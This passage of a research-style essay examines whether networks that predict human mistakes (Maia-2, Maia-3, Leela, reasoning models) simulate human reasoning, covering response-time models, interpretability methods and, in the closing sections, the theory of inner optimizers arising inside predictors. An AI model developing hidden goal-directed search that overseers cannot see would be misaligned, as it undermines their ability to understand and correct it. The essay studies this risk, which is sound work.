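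In a further test, the simulation matched the pupils about as well when the program kept four facts at random as when the model chose the important ones. Balog and Bakken conclude that the amount of information matters most, and they don't claim that the model reads or remembers as a child does. This supports the weak version of the thesis, because including a limit on children's memory improved the simulation even though the simulation didn't reproduce how children decide what to remember.

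## What do response times and intermediate steps reveal?

A simulated pupil can get about as many questions wrong as a real one without reading or remembering the way a child does. Answers alone don't show how the pupil reached them, because many different procedures can produce the same mistake. We can rule out some of these procedures by recording how long a person takes and what they look at or say before answering.

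In the invented chess position, 40% of players made a tempting capture, and there were three possible explanations. They predict the same move, but all their other predictions differ.

| Why the player captures | Thinking time | Looks at the piece that can punish the capture? | With more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped before considering the reply | Short | No | Usually avoids the trap |
| Saw the reply but misjudged the position after it | Long | Yes | Often still captures |
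| Follows a rule of never refusing a free piece | Short | No | Still captures |

If a player pauses for a long time before a mistake and looks at the piece that punishes it, this suggests misjudgment. Neither response times nor eye movements can distinguish a player who stopped thinking early from one who follows the rule, but giving players more time might.

### Gathering evidence until a decision

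Evidence-accumulation models predict choices, errors and response times together. They assume that a person gathers noisy evidence about the options and decides when it reaches a set level. In the drift-diffusion model, which Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, apply to chess, the evidence for the better of two moves after time $t$ is

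$$Z_t = \delta t + \alpha B_t.$$

The drift $\delta$ is how quickly the evidence tends to build up for the better move, $B_t$ is random noise that accumulates over time, and $\alpha$ is the size of the noise. The player chooses the better move if $Z_t$ reaches $b$ and the worse one if it reaches $-b$. For a player who starts at zero, this gives

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2\delta b/\alpha^2}}, \qquad \text{mean time} = \frac{b}{\delta}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\delta b}{\alpha^2}\right).$$

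Raising $b$ makes the player slower and more accurate. If the drift is always the same, mistakes take as long on average as correct choices.

Suppose Ann and Ben each choose the better move 80% of the time. Ann finds every position equally hard. Ben gets 95% right in the half he finds easy and 65% right in the other half. If both have the same noise and the same $b$, set so that $b^2/\alpha^2$ is 10 seconds, the model predicts these times.

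| Player | Accuracy | Mean time when right | Mean time when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80% | 8.7 seconds | 8.7 seconds |
| Ben | 80% | 7.6 seconds | 9.2 seconds |

Ben's mistakes are slower because most of them come from the positions he finds hard. A player who leans toward a tempting move from the start would instead make fast mistakes, because settling on that move takes less evidence.

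The model still needs someone to specify the options and the drift. It can predict how often and how quickly a player will choose a tempting capture over the best move, but not which of 30 legal moves will tempt him.

### Thinking longer where it helps

If people use their thinking time well, they should spend more of it where it is likely to improve the decision. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, tested this on 12.5 million Lichess games. They measured the benefit of thinking in each position as

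$$\Delta U = U(m_{\text{deep}}) - U(m_{\text{shallow}}).$$

Here $m_{\text{shallow}}$ is the move that Stockfish ranks highest when it searches one half-move ahead, and $m_{\text{deep}}$ is the move it ranks highest when it searches about 15 half-moves ahead. $U$ is the chance of winning after each move, according to the deep search. If the shallow search favors a capture that leaves a 0.40 chance of winning, and the deep search finds a move that leaves 0.60, the benefit is 0.20. If both searches give the same move, the benefit is zero. This benefit is the value of computation from resource-rational analysis before subtracting a penalty for the time and effort of thinking.

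Players thought longer where the benefit was larger. As the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, average time per move rose by about 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games and 0.67 seconds in one-minute games. The relationship was modestly stronger among higher-rated players. It was weak within individual games, with correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.2, so most of the variation in a player's thinking time had other causes.

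Players can't know how much thinking will help until they've done it. Russek and colleagues also estimated an expected benefit, which is high when several moves look similar in value and a deeper search could easily change their order. This expected benefit predicted thinking times better than the actual benefit did. Players slowed down when it was high, even in positions where the deeper search didn't change the preferred move.

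Models of planning usually have to assume how much time is worth, but the researchers also measured this, using game results to calculate how much a player's chance of winning falls as the clock runs down. Weighing this loss against the benefit of thinking correctly predicts that thinking time rises more and more slowly as the benefit grows. But players changed their pace less than they should have as their time ran out.

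These results don't show how players decide when to think. Russek and colleagues don't claim that players calculate the benefit of thinking, and a simple habit of slowing down when several pieces are under attack might produce a similar pattern.

### Do players divide their time well?

A player who divides time perfectly stops thinking when another second would improve the current move by exactly as much as that second would be worth later in the game. In *A Check for Rational Inattention*, Howard (2021) used millions of Lichess moves to test whether players do this. To estimate how much extra seconds improve a move, he compared moves the same player made at the same turn, in similarly good positions, under different time limits. He estimated the value of saving time by comparing how often players with different amounts of time left went on to win.

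Howard found no reliable difference between the two values for the best players, although the test could have missed a small one. Weaker players spent too long on their moves when time was short. In 30-second games, all but the top fifth of players did this.

Lichess beeps and changes the color of the clock when a player is low on time. Howard found that after this warning, players moved faster and made larger mistakes on average, and that weaker players reacted more strongly. The warning doesn't change the player's goal or the position, so a prediction based only on those would miss its effect.

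### Why slower moves are often worse

Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, found that professional chess players' slower moves in tournaments tend to be worse, even after accounting for time pressure and the difficulty of the position. They measured difficulty by how much searching an engine had to do and how far the best move was ahead of the second-best. In the 2022 version of the study, which covers over 80,000 moves by players rated at least 2500, each extra minute of thought was associated with a 1.6-percentage-point lower chance of choosing the engine's top move.

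Selection could explain why slower decisions are less accurate, since people stop early when the answer is clear to them and keep thinking when they are stuck. The Neuroscience News headline *Thinking Longer Leads to Worse Decisions* instead implies cause and effect. In the model of Ben, the moves he makes after 5 seconds are right 82% of the time, and those he makes after 20 seconds are right 71% of the time. The slow moves come mostly from positions he finds hard. Requiring more evidence before deciding would still make him more accurate in every position.

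An engine's difficulty measures can't fully remove this effect because they don't capture what a particular player finds confusing. Sunde and colleagues discuss this kind of selection and consider their results consistent with drift-diffusion models in which players are unsure how much the moves differ in value.

Howard's results also suggest that slower moves look worse because players take longer on harder ones, rather than because thinking longer does harm. When he used the different time limits to isolate the effect of thinking time, extra time improved moves. But his games allowed each player at most 15 minutes, while the professionals had at least two hours, so some of the professionals may still have thought too much.

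The cause of a long pause may not matter for predicting mistakes, because a mistake is more likely after a long pause in either case. But an observer who wants to predict a move before the player starts thinking must also predict the pause.

### Predicting a time without spending it

Allie, the chess network that searches longer when it predicts a person would think longer, learned to predict thinking times from human games. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.70 between its predictions and people's times in blitz games. The predictions are usually too short, probably because most blitz moves take under five seconds and the training rewards cautious guesses. Some opponents also complained that Allie paused for a long time when there was only one reasonable move.

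Allie predicts a player's thinking time and move probabilities in a single pass through the network, so predicting 30 seconds takes no more computation than predicting one second. Its accuracy in predicting when people hesitate therefore doesn't show that it thinks through the position as they do.

The drift-diffusion model is easier to prove wrong than Centaur because the same $\delta$, $b$ and $\alpha$ determine both how often a player errs and how long each choice takes. A modeler can't adjust the predicted times without also changing the predicted choices. By contrast, the researchers who tested Centaur fitted a separate statistical model to link its uncertainty to people's response times.

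### Watching people think

Researchers can observe some of a person's intermediate steps directly. In a think-aloud study, people say what they are considering as they work. Eye tracking records where they look. Other experiments hide information and record which pieces people choose to uncover, as in the route-planning and gambling tasks.

Verbal reports, eye movements and clicks each give incomplete evidence of how people think. People can describe only the thoughts they notice, and talking may change how they think. A chess player can look at a piece without considering what it threatens, or remember where it is without looking. Clicking to reveal information takes effort, so people may inspect less than they would if everything were visible.

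Asking people for several answers also gives a partial record of their thinking. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022), chess players gave a quick choice, then other candidate moves, then their final choice. These answers can show whether a player never thought of the right move or considered it and rejected it. Less skilled players had more trouble with short-term tactics than with long-term strategy, especially under time pressure.

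Think-aloud studies suggest that expert chess players search deeper than weaker players, according to Russek and colleagues. Some researchers attribute this to experts recognizing larger groups of pieces at once, which would make each step of the search easier. A record of the moves a player considered doesn't show whether the recognition or the deeper search developed first.

### Response times and written reasoning

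Reasoning models are language models that write out steps before they answer. The number of tokens (words or parts of words) they write roughly measures how much work they do. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) gave people and reasoning models seven types of problem, including arithmetic and puzzles with colored grids. Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens.

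*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports the correlations for one of these models, DeepSeek-R1. Within a type of problem, the average correlation between token counts and human response times was 0.57. Across types, the correlation was 0.97, but it was based on only seven averages.

Unlike Allie, these models did not learn from records of human thinking times; their developers rewarded them for correct answers. This makes the match more surprising, but it could come from the problems rather than from a shared way of thinking. For example, adding three numbers takes more steps than adding two under almost any method.

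Longer questions also take longer to read, which can inflate the correlation. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) controlled for length in a task where people choose between explanations, and still found a relationship. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used 50 items built from made-up words. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more on the items that took people longer, but this pattern did not hold across reasoning models in general.

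Hu and Wang tested whether the match depends on how much effort a model is told to use. They ran two of OpenAI's open models on six types of problem at low, medium and high effort. The correlations with human times hardly changed. But on arithmetic, the models also wrote about the same amount at each effort level, so this was a weak test of what happens when a model thinks more.

Their arithmetic results are more informative. They compared easier and harder versions of problems, such as sums with and without carrying. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more on the version that took people longer. Carrying reliably slowed people on problems written in numerals but not on problems written in words, and the larger model showed the same difference.

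Similar effort doesn't imply similar mistakes, because a model can write more on the problems people find hard and still get them right. Reasoning before making a forecast can also lead a model to predict that people will act more rationally than they do, as the tests on gambles showed.

### Does the writing produce the answer?

The length of a model's written reasoning may reflect how hard a problem is, even if the content doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. Similarly, a pupil might take longer over a sum that needs carrying, then explain it using a textbook method they didn't follow. De Varda told MIT News that the models' reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and thinks the real computation probably happens inside the network in a form that isn't language.

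Models can also solve some problems without writing out their reasoning. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) compared one attempt with written reasoning to several attempts without it on two sets of proof problems. The single attempts solved 34.8% and 5.5% of the problems, and the repeated ones solved 36.4% and 6.9% with about a quarter of the text. A model that can reach an answer without written reasoning may still use that reasoning when it does write it out.

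Hu and Wang argue that the writing can't be mere filler, because filler would vary only with rough features such as question length, not with whether a sum needs carrying. They acknowledge that this doesn't show whether the content is accurate. In a study they describe, models learned to imitate another model's written reasoning. The writing kept its form, but its average correlation with human response times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. Steps that look right can therefore be a poor guide to how hard people find a problem.

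### Testing for simulation

Suppose a language model imitates a pupil who skips zeros when borrowing, and writes out the steps that lead from 305 − 167 to the wrong answer, 48. Such steps would be good evidence that a model is simulating someone's reasoning if they predicted the person's errors on new problems and if changing the steps changed the model's answer.

If the model is following that procedure, it should answer 402 − 148 with 164 instead of the correct 254. The real pupil should too, barring a slip or a change of bug. If the model gives 164 but the pupil consistently gives another answer, the model is following a different procedure from the pupil's.

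A researcher can then edit the model's steps for the first problem so that the 0 becomes a 9 after the borrow. A model that relies on its written steps should now answer 138. If it still answers 48, the answer probably didn't depend on that step. The model could still be simulating the pupil, though, by working through the faulty procedure internally without using the steps it writes.

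## What happens inside a network that predicts chess players' mistakes?

Researchers can look for a model's reasoning in its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, even when it doesn't write that reasoning out. In chess networks, they have looked for facts that weak players overlook and for information about future moves. The evidence on overlooked facts comes mainly from Maia-2, which predicts human moves, and the evidence on future moves mainly from the network in the Leela engine, which learned from strong computer play.

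### Reading and changing activations

A linear probe tests whether a network's activations contain a fact about the position, such as that a knight is under attack. Researchers collect activations from positions where the fact is true and positions where it is false, then train a simple formula to tell them apart. The formula multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If the formula works on new positions, the network represents the fact, but may not use it to choose a move.

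To find out whether the network uses some information, researchers have to change the activations. One method is activation patching, which uses two nearly identical positions:

1. They run the network on the original position and note the probability it gives to the best move.
2. They run it on an altered position, where moving or removing a piece has changed which move is best, and save the activations.
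3. They run the original position again, but replace the activations for one square at one layer (a stage of the computation) with the saved ones.

If the probability of the best move falls sharply, the replaced activations carried information that the network needed.

A single activation usually contributes to many concepts, so changing it has mixed effects. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the concepts. It rewrites the activations $x$ as a longer list of features, then uses the features to reconstruct the activations as $\hat{x}$. Its training minimizes

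$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of active features}),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for using many features at once. Researchers can then find the features that respond to a concept, such as a fork (an attack on two pieces at once), and strengthen them to see what happens. This is called steering.

### What Maia-2 represents when it predicts a blunder

Maia-2 might predict worse moves at low ratings because it represents less about the position, or because it uses the same information differently. *Playing Dumb* tested both explanations on 1.15 million positions. For each position, Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest rating, switches to the best move at some higher rating, and doesn't switch back. The researchers kept the board and the network's weights the same and changed only the rating.

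The researchers defined 172 concepts that a program can check from the current board. Most record whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. The others include forks, exposed kings and pins (where a piece can't move without exposing its king). In 93.6% of the positions, the move predicted at a low rating failed to address at least one concept that the move predicted at a high rating did. It might leave a threatened piece where it was, for example.

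The probes were about 96% accurate on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy typically varied by only about half a percentage point across ratings. Probes trained at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate when tested at the lowest. Maia-2 therefore represents a threat about equally well whether it predicts that the player will respond to the threat or ignore it.

Maia-2's design makes this result less surprising. Its first stage extracts features from the board before the rating has any effect, so later stages would have to erase information about a threat for the probes to miss it. Maia-2 also has to predict the moves of players who differ even at the same rating. Some players rated 1100 notice the threat, and Maia-2 needs to represent it to estimate how many will respond.

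### Recovering the best move

The researchers next tried to get better moves out of the low-rating activations. They retrained only Maia-2's output layer, separately for each of the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions. This layer turns the final 1,024 activations into a score for each move and contains 8.2% of the network's parameters. In another test, they left the network's weights unchanged and used a sparse autoencoder to strengthen the features associated with each concept.

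The table shows how often Maia-2 then predicted the best move in positions it had not trained on.

| Rating | Original network | Random features strengthened | Concept features strengthened | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
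| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

An output layer trained only on activations from the highest rating still reached 80.0% in the lowest band, so it must have relied on information that high-rating and low-rating activations share. Steering changed the probes' accuracy by less than one point on average.

A network can detect the same threat at two ratings and still predict different moves. In a simplified example, a player can either save a threatened knight or capture a free pawn. The "knight threatened" feature has strength 1 at every rating, while the "free pawn" feature has strength 2 at a low rating and 0.5 at a high one. If the output layer compares these strengths, it predicts the capture at the low rating and the knight's rescue at the high one. A probe would detect the threat in both cases. If retraining tripled the output layer's weight on the threat, saving the knight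 would outscore the capture 3 to 2 at the low rating. Strengthening the threat feature itself would have the same effect.

This suggests that Maia-2 represents what a novice misses but gives it less weight. A beginner who loses a knight may not have noticed the attack, in which case Maia-2 predicts the mistake without reproducing its cause. But beginners also ignore threats they have seen, perhaps because they are focused on their own attack. The study examined only the network, so it can't show which explanation fits the players.

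Retraining shows what someone can recover from the activations, but not how Maia-2 normally changes its predictions with the player's rating. The original output layer is the same for every rating and receives the rating only through the activations, so the change must begin earlier in the network.

The choice of positions also makes recovery easier. Maia-2 already finds the best move in all of them at a high enough rating, and in the retraining tests the best move always deals with the chosen concept. An output layer could therefore learn a narrow rule that would often fail elsewhere, such as "move or defend the threatened piece". When the researchers tested each new output layer on positions chosen for other concepts, it did worse than the original in all but the lowest band. They take this as evidence that the recovered knowledge is specific to each concept, but narrow rules would produce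 the same result.

All 172 concepts describe the current board, and none covers what will happen two moves later. The researchers leave the study of planning over several moves to future work.

### Where the rating has its effect

Maia-3 also changes how it processes a position when its rating input changes. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, removed the network's attention heads one at a time. Attention heads are components that pass information between squares, and the version he tested has 16 in each of its eight layers. He measured how much each removal changed a move's score, then calculated the average depth of the effect:

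$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell},$$

where $m_\ell$ is the total size of the changes from removing heads in layer $\ell$. If half the effect came from layer 2 and half from layer 6, the depth would be 4.

Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 increased the depth for knight forks by 0.88 layers. One early head contributed about the same amount at every rating, while two later heads contributed four to eight times as much at the highest rating as at the lowest. As in Maia-2, a higher rating seems to make some existing computations contribute more.

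This doesn't show that Maia-3 looks further ahead at higher ratings, because the depth also increased for blunders and for quiet moves that attack nothing. Litman thought the increase might be larger for puzzles that require more look-ahead, so he measured how much more the depth rose for each puzzle's solution than for the best other move. The difference was 0.15 layers for checkmates in one move, 0.10 for checkmates in two and 0.12 for checkmates in three, with overlapping margins of error. This is only indirect evidence about look-ahead, because a network could look ahead without using deeper layers for longer sequences.

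### Look-ahead in Leela

The chess engine Leela normally combines a network with a search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network alone. It chooses a move in a single pass and still reaches a rating above 2600 on Lichess. They used 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solves but a weaker network doesn't. Each puzzle has one best sequence, in which the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

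They found three kinds of evidence that the network uses the third move to choose the first:

- Patching the square where the third move lands had a large effect. At layer 10, the average effect would lower a 50% probability for the correct first move to 13%. Apart from the first move's landing square and the altered square itself, no other square came close.
- One attention head often passes information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting a single number in this head to zero would lower a 50% probability to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles.
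- A probe could identify the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

Some of the network's attention heads follow the movement of a particular piece. If the third move is a rook move, some of the heads that follow rooks seem to compute what the rook would do on its new square. Blocking the information those heads carry from that square strongly reduced the probability the network gave to the correct first move in 60% of the puzzles tested.

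Jenner and colleagues chose difficult puzzles where look-ahead seemed likely, so the results don't show how often the network uses it in ordinary play. In most of the puzzles, the opponent immediately captures a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the others. The study examined only one sequence of moves in each puzzle, so it did not test whether the network compares alternatives, as a search program would.

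*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's own third and fourth. Probes detected the seventh move with low accuracy, though still better than in a random network. The attention head from the earlier study also carried information back from these later moves.

Cruz also tested 609 positions where the network was split between two good first moves. Disrupting the third move of one sequence often made the network favor the other sequence. This is some evidence that the network considers more than one possibility, though Cruz says the results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

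Leela's developers trained this network to reproduce the choices of a search program guided by an earlier network. It is therefore also a kind of predictor, but it predicts a strong search program rather than people who make mistakes. Its look-ahead is evidence that a network can develop this ability while learning to predict the results of search.

### Correct answers the network rejects

Look-ahead can find the right move without determining the network's choice. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, sent the activations from each of Leela's layers directly to its output stage to see which move each would produce. In one puzzle, the early layers produced greedy captures, a later layer produced a check, and the final output was the correct knight sacrifice.

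In other puzzles, a middle layer found the solution but the final output was a different move. The team collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. Sacrifices appeared in 87.3% of them, and the network usually replaced the solution with a quiet move. The earlier tests still detected look-ahead in these puzzles. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved.

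Sandmann and colleagues argue that a learned preference for safe play overrides the solution. When they changed the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of puzzles, the success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, although the change made the network fail 129 puzzles it had previously solved.

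Some of this improvement may have come simply from making the network more aggressive. Chess puzzles often reward sacrifices and attacks, so greater aggression should help a network solve them whatever caused its mistakes. With the same change, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, and those puzzles had no correct answer to override.

If the team is right, reproducing Leela's look-ahead would not be enough to predict these mistakes, because look-ahead finds the correct move. A predictor would also need to account for the network's bias toward safe moves.

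### Plans in a Sokoban network

Networks can also represent plans in other games. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze, and one bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network trained with rewards for solving the game. A probe could predict where boxes would move up to 50 steps later with over 90% accuracy.

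Changing the activations that this probe read made a box move in the chosen direction 49% of the time. A probe for the player's own direction also predicted fairly well, but changing its activations had the intended effect only 7% of the time. A network can therefore contain information that predicts its actions but has little influence on them.

The planned route became longer and more accurate when the network had extra steps to compute before moving. The network also learned to walk in circles at the start of some puzzles, which gave it time to improve the plan.

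Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching, which they define as generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. They found strong evidence of a plan but little evidence of search, though they have low confidence that search is absent. A network that represents its future actions may not be an inner optimizer, because it may not be searching for actions that serve an objective.

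### Testing a predictor of human moves

Researchers have studied look-ahead in networks trained to play well, and the use of chess concepts in a network trained to imitate people. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of look-ahead in a network that predicts human moves. Litman's work with puzzles comes closest, but it measures where the computation happens, not whether it involves future moves. *Chessformer* reports features for forks and pins in Maia-3, and says that understanding how the network supports planning needs deeper analysis.

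Maia-3 would suit such a test because, like Leela, it represents each square separately. Maia-2 mixes information from the whole board in each of its internal units, so researchers couldn't patch one square at a time. They would also need a version of Maia-3 that doesn't take earlier positions as input, since those might reveal a player's plan without any look-ahead by the network.

The best test positions would contain a trap, such as a tempting capture that loses to the opponent's reply. Researchers could check whether the network represents that reply and what follows it, and whether changing this information changes the predicted move. Comparing the results across player ratings would then distinguish three possibilities.

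| Low rating | High rating | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't represent the reply | Represents and uses the reply | The network reproduces a limit on how far weak players look |
| Represents the reply but gives it little weight | Gives the reply more weight | The network looks ahead at every rating, then discounts the result for weak players |
| Doesn't represent the reply | Doesn't represent the reply | The network recognizes which positions fool weak players without looking ahead |

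The first result would support the strong version of the thesis, especially if the network's look-ahead shortened at the same ratings as people's. The second would extend the Maia-2 findings from the current board to future moves.

Researchers could not establish the third result just by failing to find the opponent's reply with patching. Even in Leela, patching the square of the reply had little effect of its own, although probes could detect information about the reply. Researchers would also need to look for the player's following move, as the Leela studies did.

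## Does predicting mistakes push a predictor to run the agent's reasoning?

Until someone tests Maia-3 or a similar network for look-ahead, the main reason to expect simulation inside a predictor of people is a theoretical argument:

1. People's mistakes are partly predictable.
2. Which mistakes a person makes depends on the details of how that person thinks.
3. Training rewards a predictor for getting the mistakes right.
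4. The cheapest way to get them right is to run a similar process of thought.
5. That process pursues goals.
6. A predictor that runs it therefore contains an inner optimizer.

### Where the argument comes from

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) gave the standard account of inner optimizers, which it calls mesa-optimizers. Under its definition, a system is an optimizer only if it searches for good results. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because it keeps water in without searching for ways to do so.

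Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting people might require "a process similar to human judgment, complete with internal motives". A system that can reason about people's planning could reuse the same machinery to plan for itself. They offer this only as a possibility, and most of their examples involve reinforcement learning. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says that inner optimizers can arise in any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including one that predicts the next word.

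In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals "in order to decide how to think", because it has to choose what to find out and how to solve each problem. A predictor might then contain a process that steers its attention toward whatever makes its predictions accurate. That process would be an inner optimizer, but it would not be a copy of anyone's reasoning.

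In a later essay, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) points out that training teaches language models to predict human errors, which is different from being prone to them. He imagines an actress who knows a man well enough to guess which errors he will make, and who can play him convincingly without being as error-prone as he is. He concludes that it would be surprising if language models thought as people do. The essay therefore supports the idea that predicting mistakes takes a lot of ability, but counts against the idea that it requires copying the person's thinking.

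A reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that it shows only that models are trained to predict, not how they make their predictions. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly warns against confusing the training task with the way a model carries it out, since people's brains also learn by predicting what they will sense next.

### What training rewards

Training rewards a predictor for predicting mistakes correctly. In the invented chess position, the entire 2.07-bit gap between the two predictors came from the moves where players erred. But this reward covers only the predictable part of the mistakes. In a reply to Yudkowsky, Jan Kulveit separates systematic errors from random ones. He thinks the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to emulate the process that caused it, whereas predicting a random one is like predicting lottery numbers.

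Training also doesn't reward a predictor for modeling details of a person's thinking that don't change what the person does, such as which of VanLehn's two ways of borrowing across zeros a pupil uses.

Correctly predicting rare mistakes brings little reward. Suppose simulating a player's reasoning would save 3 bits in one position out of 10,000. The average saving would be 0.0003 bits per move, while Maia-2's average penalty is about 2 bits. A network with limited capacity could probably gain more by improving its predictions in common positions.

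Perfect prediction might still require simulation, but real predictors are far from perfect. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who also replied to Yudkowsky, compares prediction to a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees an encrypted copy of the opponent's move in advance. Playing perfectly requires breaking the encryption. But a program that wins a third of its games could be choosing at random, so the difficulty of perfect play is weak evidence of what that program has learned.

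### Cheaper ways to predict a mistake

A predictor can often get a mistake right without running the reasoning behind it:

- It can store patterns, such as the moves people usually play in a familiar opening.
- It can use amortization, which means learning the results of a computation instead of running it, as the network that Bourgin's team pretrained on BEAST did.
- It can use coarse statistics of difficulty, such as the share of legal moves that are blunders.

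Suppose a beginner checks only whether the opponent can immediately take the piece he moves. A simulation might try each of the opponent's 30 replies and check whether any takes the piece. An amortized predictor could learn to recognize attacked squares and reach the same answer in one step.

Hubinger and colleagues give a simple model of when search is worthwhile. Let $P$ be the total amount of optimization that training can apply, in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates. Training can use these bits to tune the model's responses to $N$ kinds of situation. It can also build a search procedure that adds $x$ bits each time the model runs, at a cost of $f(x)$ bits. The best amount of search is

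$$x^* = \arg\max_x\; \left(\frac{P-f(x)}{N} + x\right).$$

The table shows what this implies if $P$ is 1,000 and $f(x)$ is $10x^2$.

| Kinds of situation | Best $x$ | Bits per situation with search | Bits per situation without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 100.25 | 100 |
| 100 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

Search makes almost no difference with 10 kinds of situation, but it doubles the total with 200. The model assumes that each kind needs a completely different response, but human mistakes are less varied than that. A habit of grabbing free pieces causes errors in many positions, so a predictor that learns the habit once can use it in all of them.

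The limits on a network also affect whether it runs the agent's reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues expect a preference for short programs to favor search, because a short search procedure can replace a long list of answers. They expect a limit on running time to favor ready-made rules. Maia-3 makes each prediction in one pass through a fixed number of layers, so it can't run a long step-by-step simulation. Yudkowsky notes that GPT-4 has perhaps 200 steps to predict each word of a text that may have taken someone hours to write. This makes the task harder, but it also makes the model unlikely to repeat the writer's hours of thought.

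Models that write out their reasoning have more room for simulation, and two recent studies suggest different things about how they use it. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) trained models to reason before predicting what a computer user would do next. The models' reasoning grew shorter during training and became more like general descriptions of the user's behavior. This looks more like amortization than like simulating the user's thoughts.

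In *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains language models to simulate users, models that reasoned longer did better. Supervised training cut one model's typical reasoning from 540 words to 56, and its accuracy on one benchmark fell from 60.7 to 25.7. Training that included examples of reasoning raised the length to 583 words and the accuracy to 63.0. The extra computation probably helped, though the two kinds of training may have differed in other ways. Even so, a model can reason at length about a user without following the user's own steps.

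### When the shortcuts fail

Stored patterns fail in situations that the record doesn't cover. There are about $10^{40}$ subtraction problems with two 20-digit numbers, and no record could include more than a tiny fraction of them, but a pupil's faulty procedure applies to all of them. Coarse statistics still apply to new situations, but they don't identify the particular error.

Amortization can handle new situations that resemble old ones, but has trouble with long chains of steps in which each step depends on the last. If a shortcut reproduces each step correctly 98% of the time, it gets a 20-step chain right 67% of the time and a 50-step chain right 36%. Running the procedure avoids this loss of accuracy. Most people's chess moves probably don't depend on chains this long, which fits the finding that adding search hardly improved predictions of weak players.

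Shortcuts can also fail on agents unlike those in the training data, as when networks trained on laboratory participants predicted online workers badly. A simulation might adapt better, because changing one part of it, such as how far the agent looks ahead, changes the predictions for every situation at once. But the predictor has to know which part to change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives bounds on how far an agent's past behavior determines its choices under new conditions, by considering every model that fits that behavior. When those models make different predictions, simulating one in detail doesn't show that it is correct.

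### What it costs to run someone else's reasoning

Running a weak agent's reasoning can take little compute. If a club player considers 20 positions before moving, a program can examine the same 20 almost instantly. The compute required therefore doesn't by itself rule out simulation, at least for decisions like this. But an agent that searches very little is also easy to amortize, and copying its reasoning would produce only a very limited optimizer.

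Prediction takes more computation when the predictor doesn't know whom it is predicting. The best prediction averages over all the ways the person might think, as Jacob, Gupta and Andreas averaged over possible search budgets. With five possible search depths, ten sets of habits and four possible false beliefs, there are 200 combinations. Simulating each separately could take up to 200 times as much computation as the person used. A predictor can reduce this by ruling out some combinations from earlier moves, or by using one deep search to see what shallower searches would choose.

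Yudkowsky illustrates this with a person inventing nonsense words. The person can easily make up the next word, but a predictor would have to know them extraordinarily well to give that exact word a 20% probability. He thinks most of the work would go into figuring out who is speaking. Kulveit replies that a predictor with limited resources would not attempt such precise predictions, because the same effort could improve its predictions more elsewhere.

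A predictor may therefore need more ability than the person it predicts, and use it differently. Christiano distinguishes a model that reasons in order to predict what people would say from one that reasons *via* predicting what people would say, by copying useful human steps. To see how much a model relies on copying, he suggests having it forecast how a news story will turn out, both directly and by predicting what a person would write while thinking the question through. If the second forecast is better, some of the model's ability comes from copying human steps. Christiano thought in 2023 that each method was better in some ways.

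### A planner inside a predictor

Many mistakes come from processes that don't search for the best action. A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger is following a fixed rule, and a customer who leaves a card in a cash machine has forgotten a step. A predictor could copy both processes exactly without containing an optimizer.

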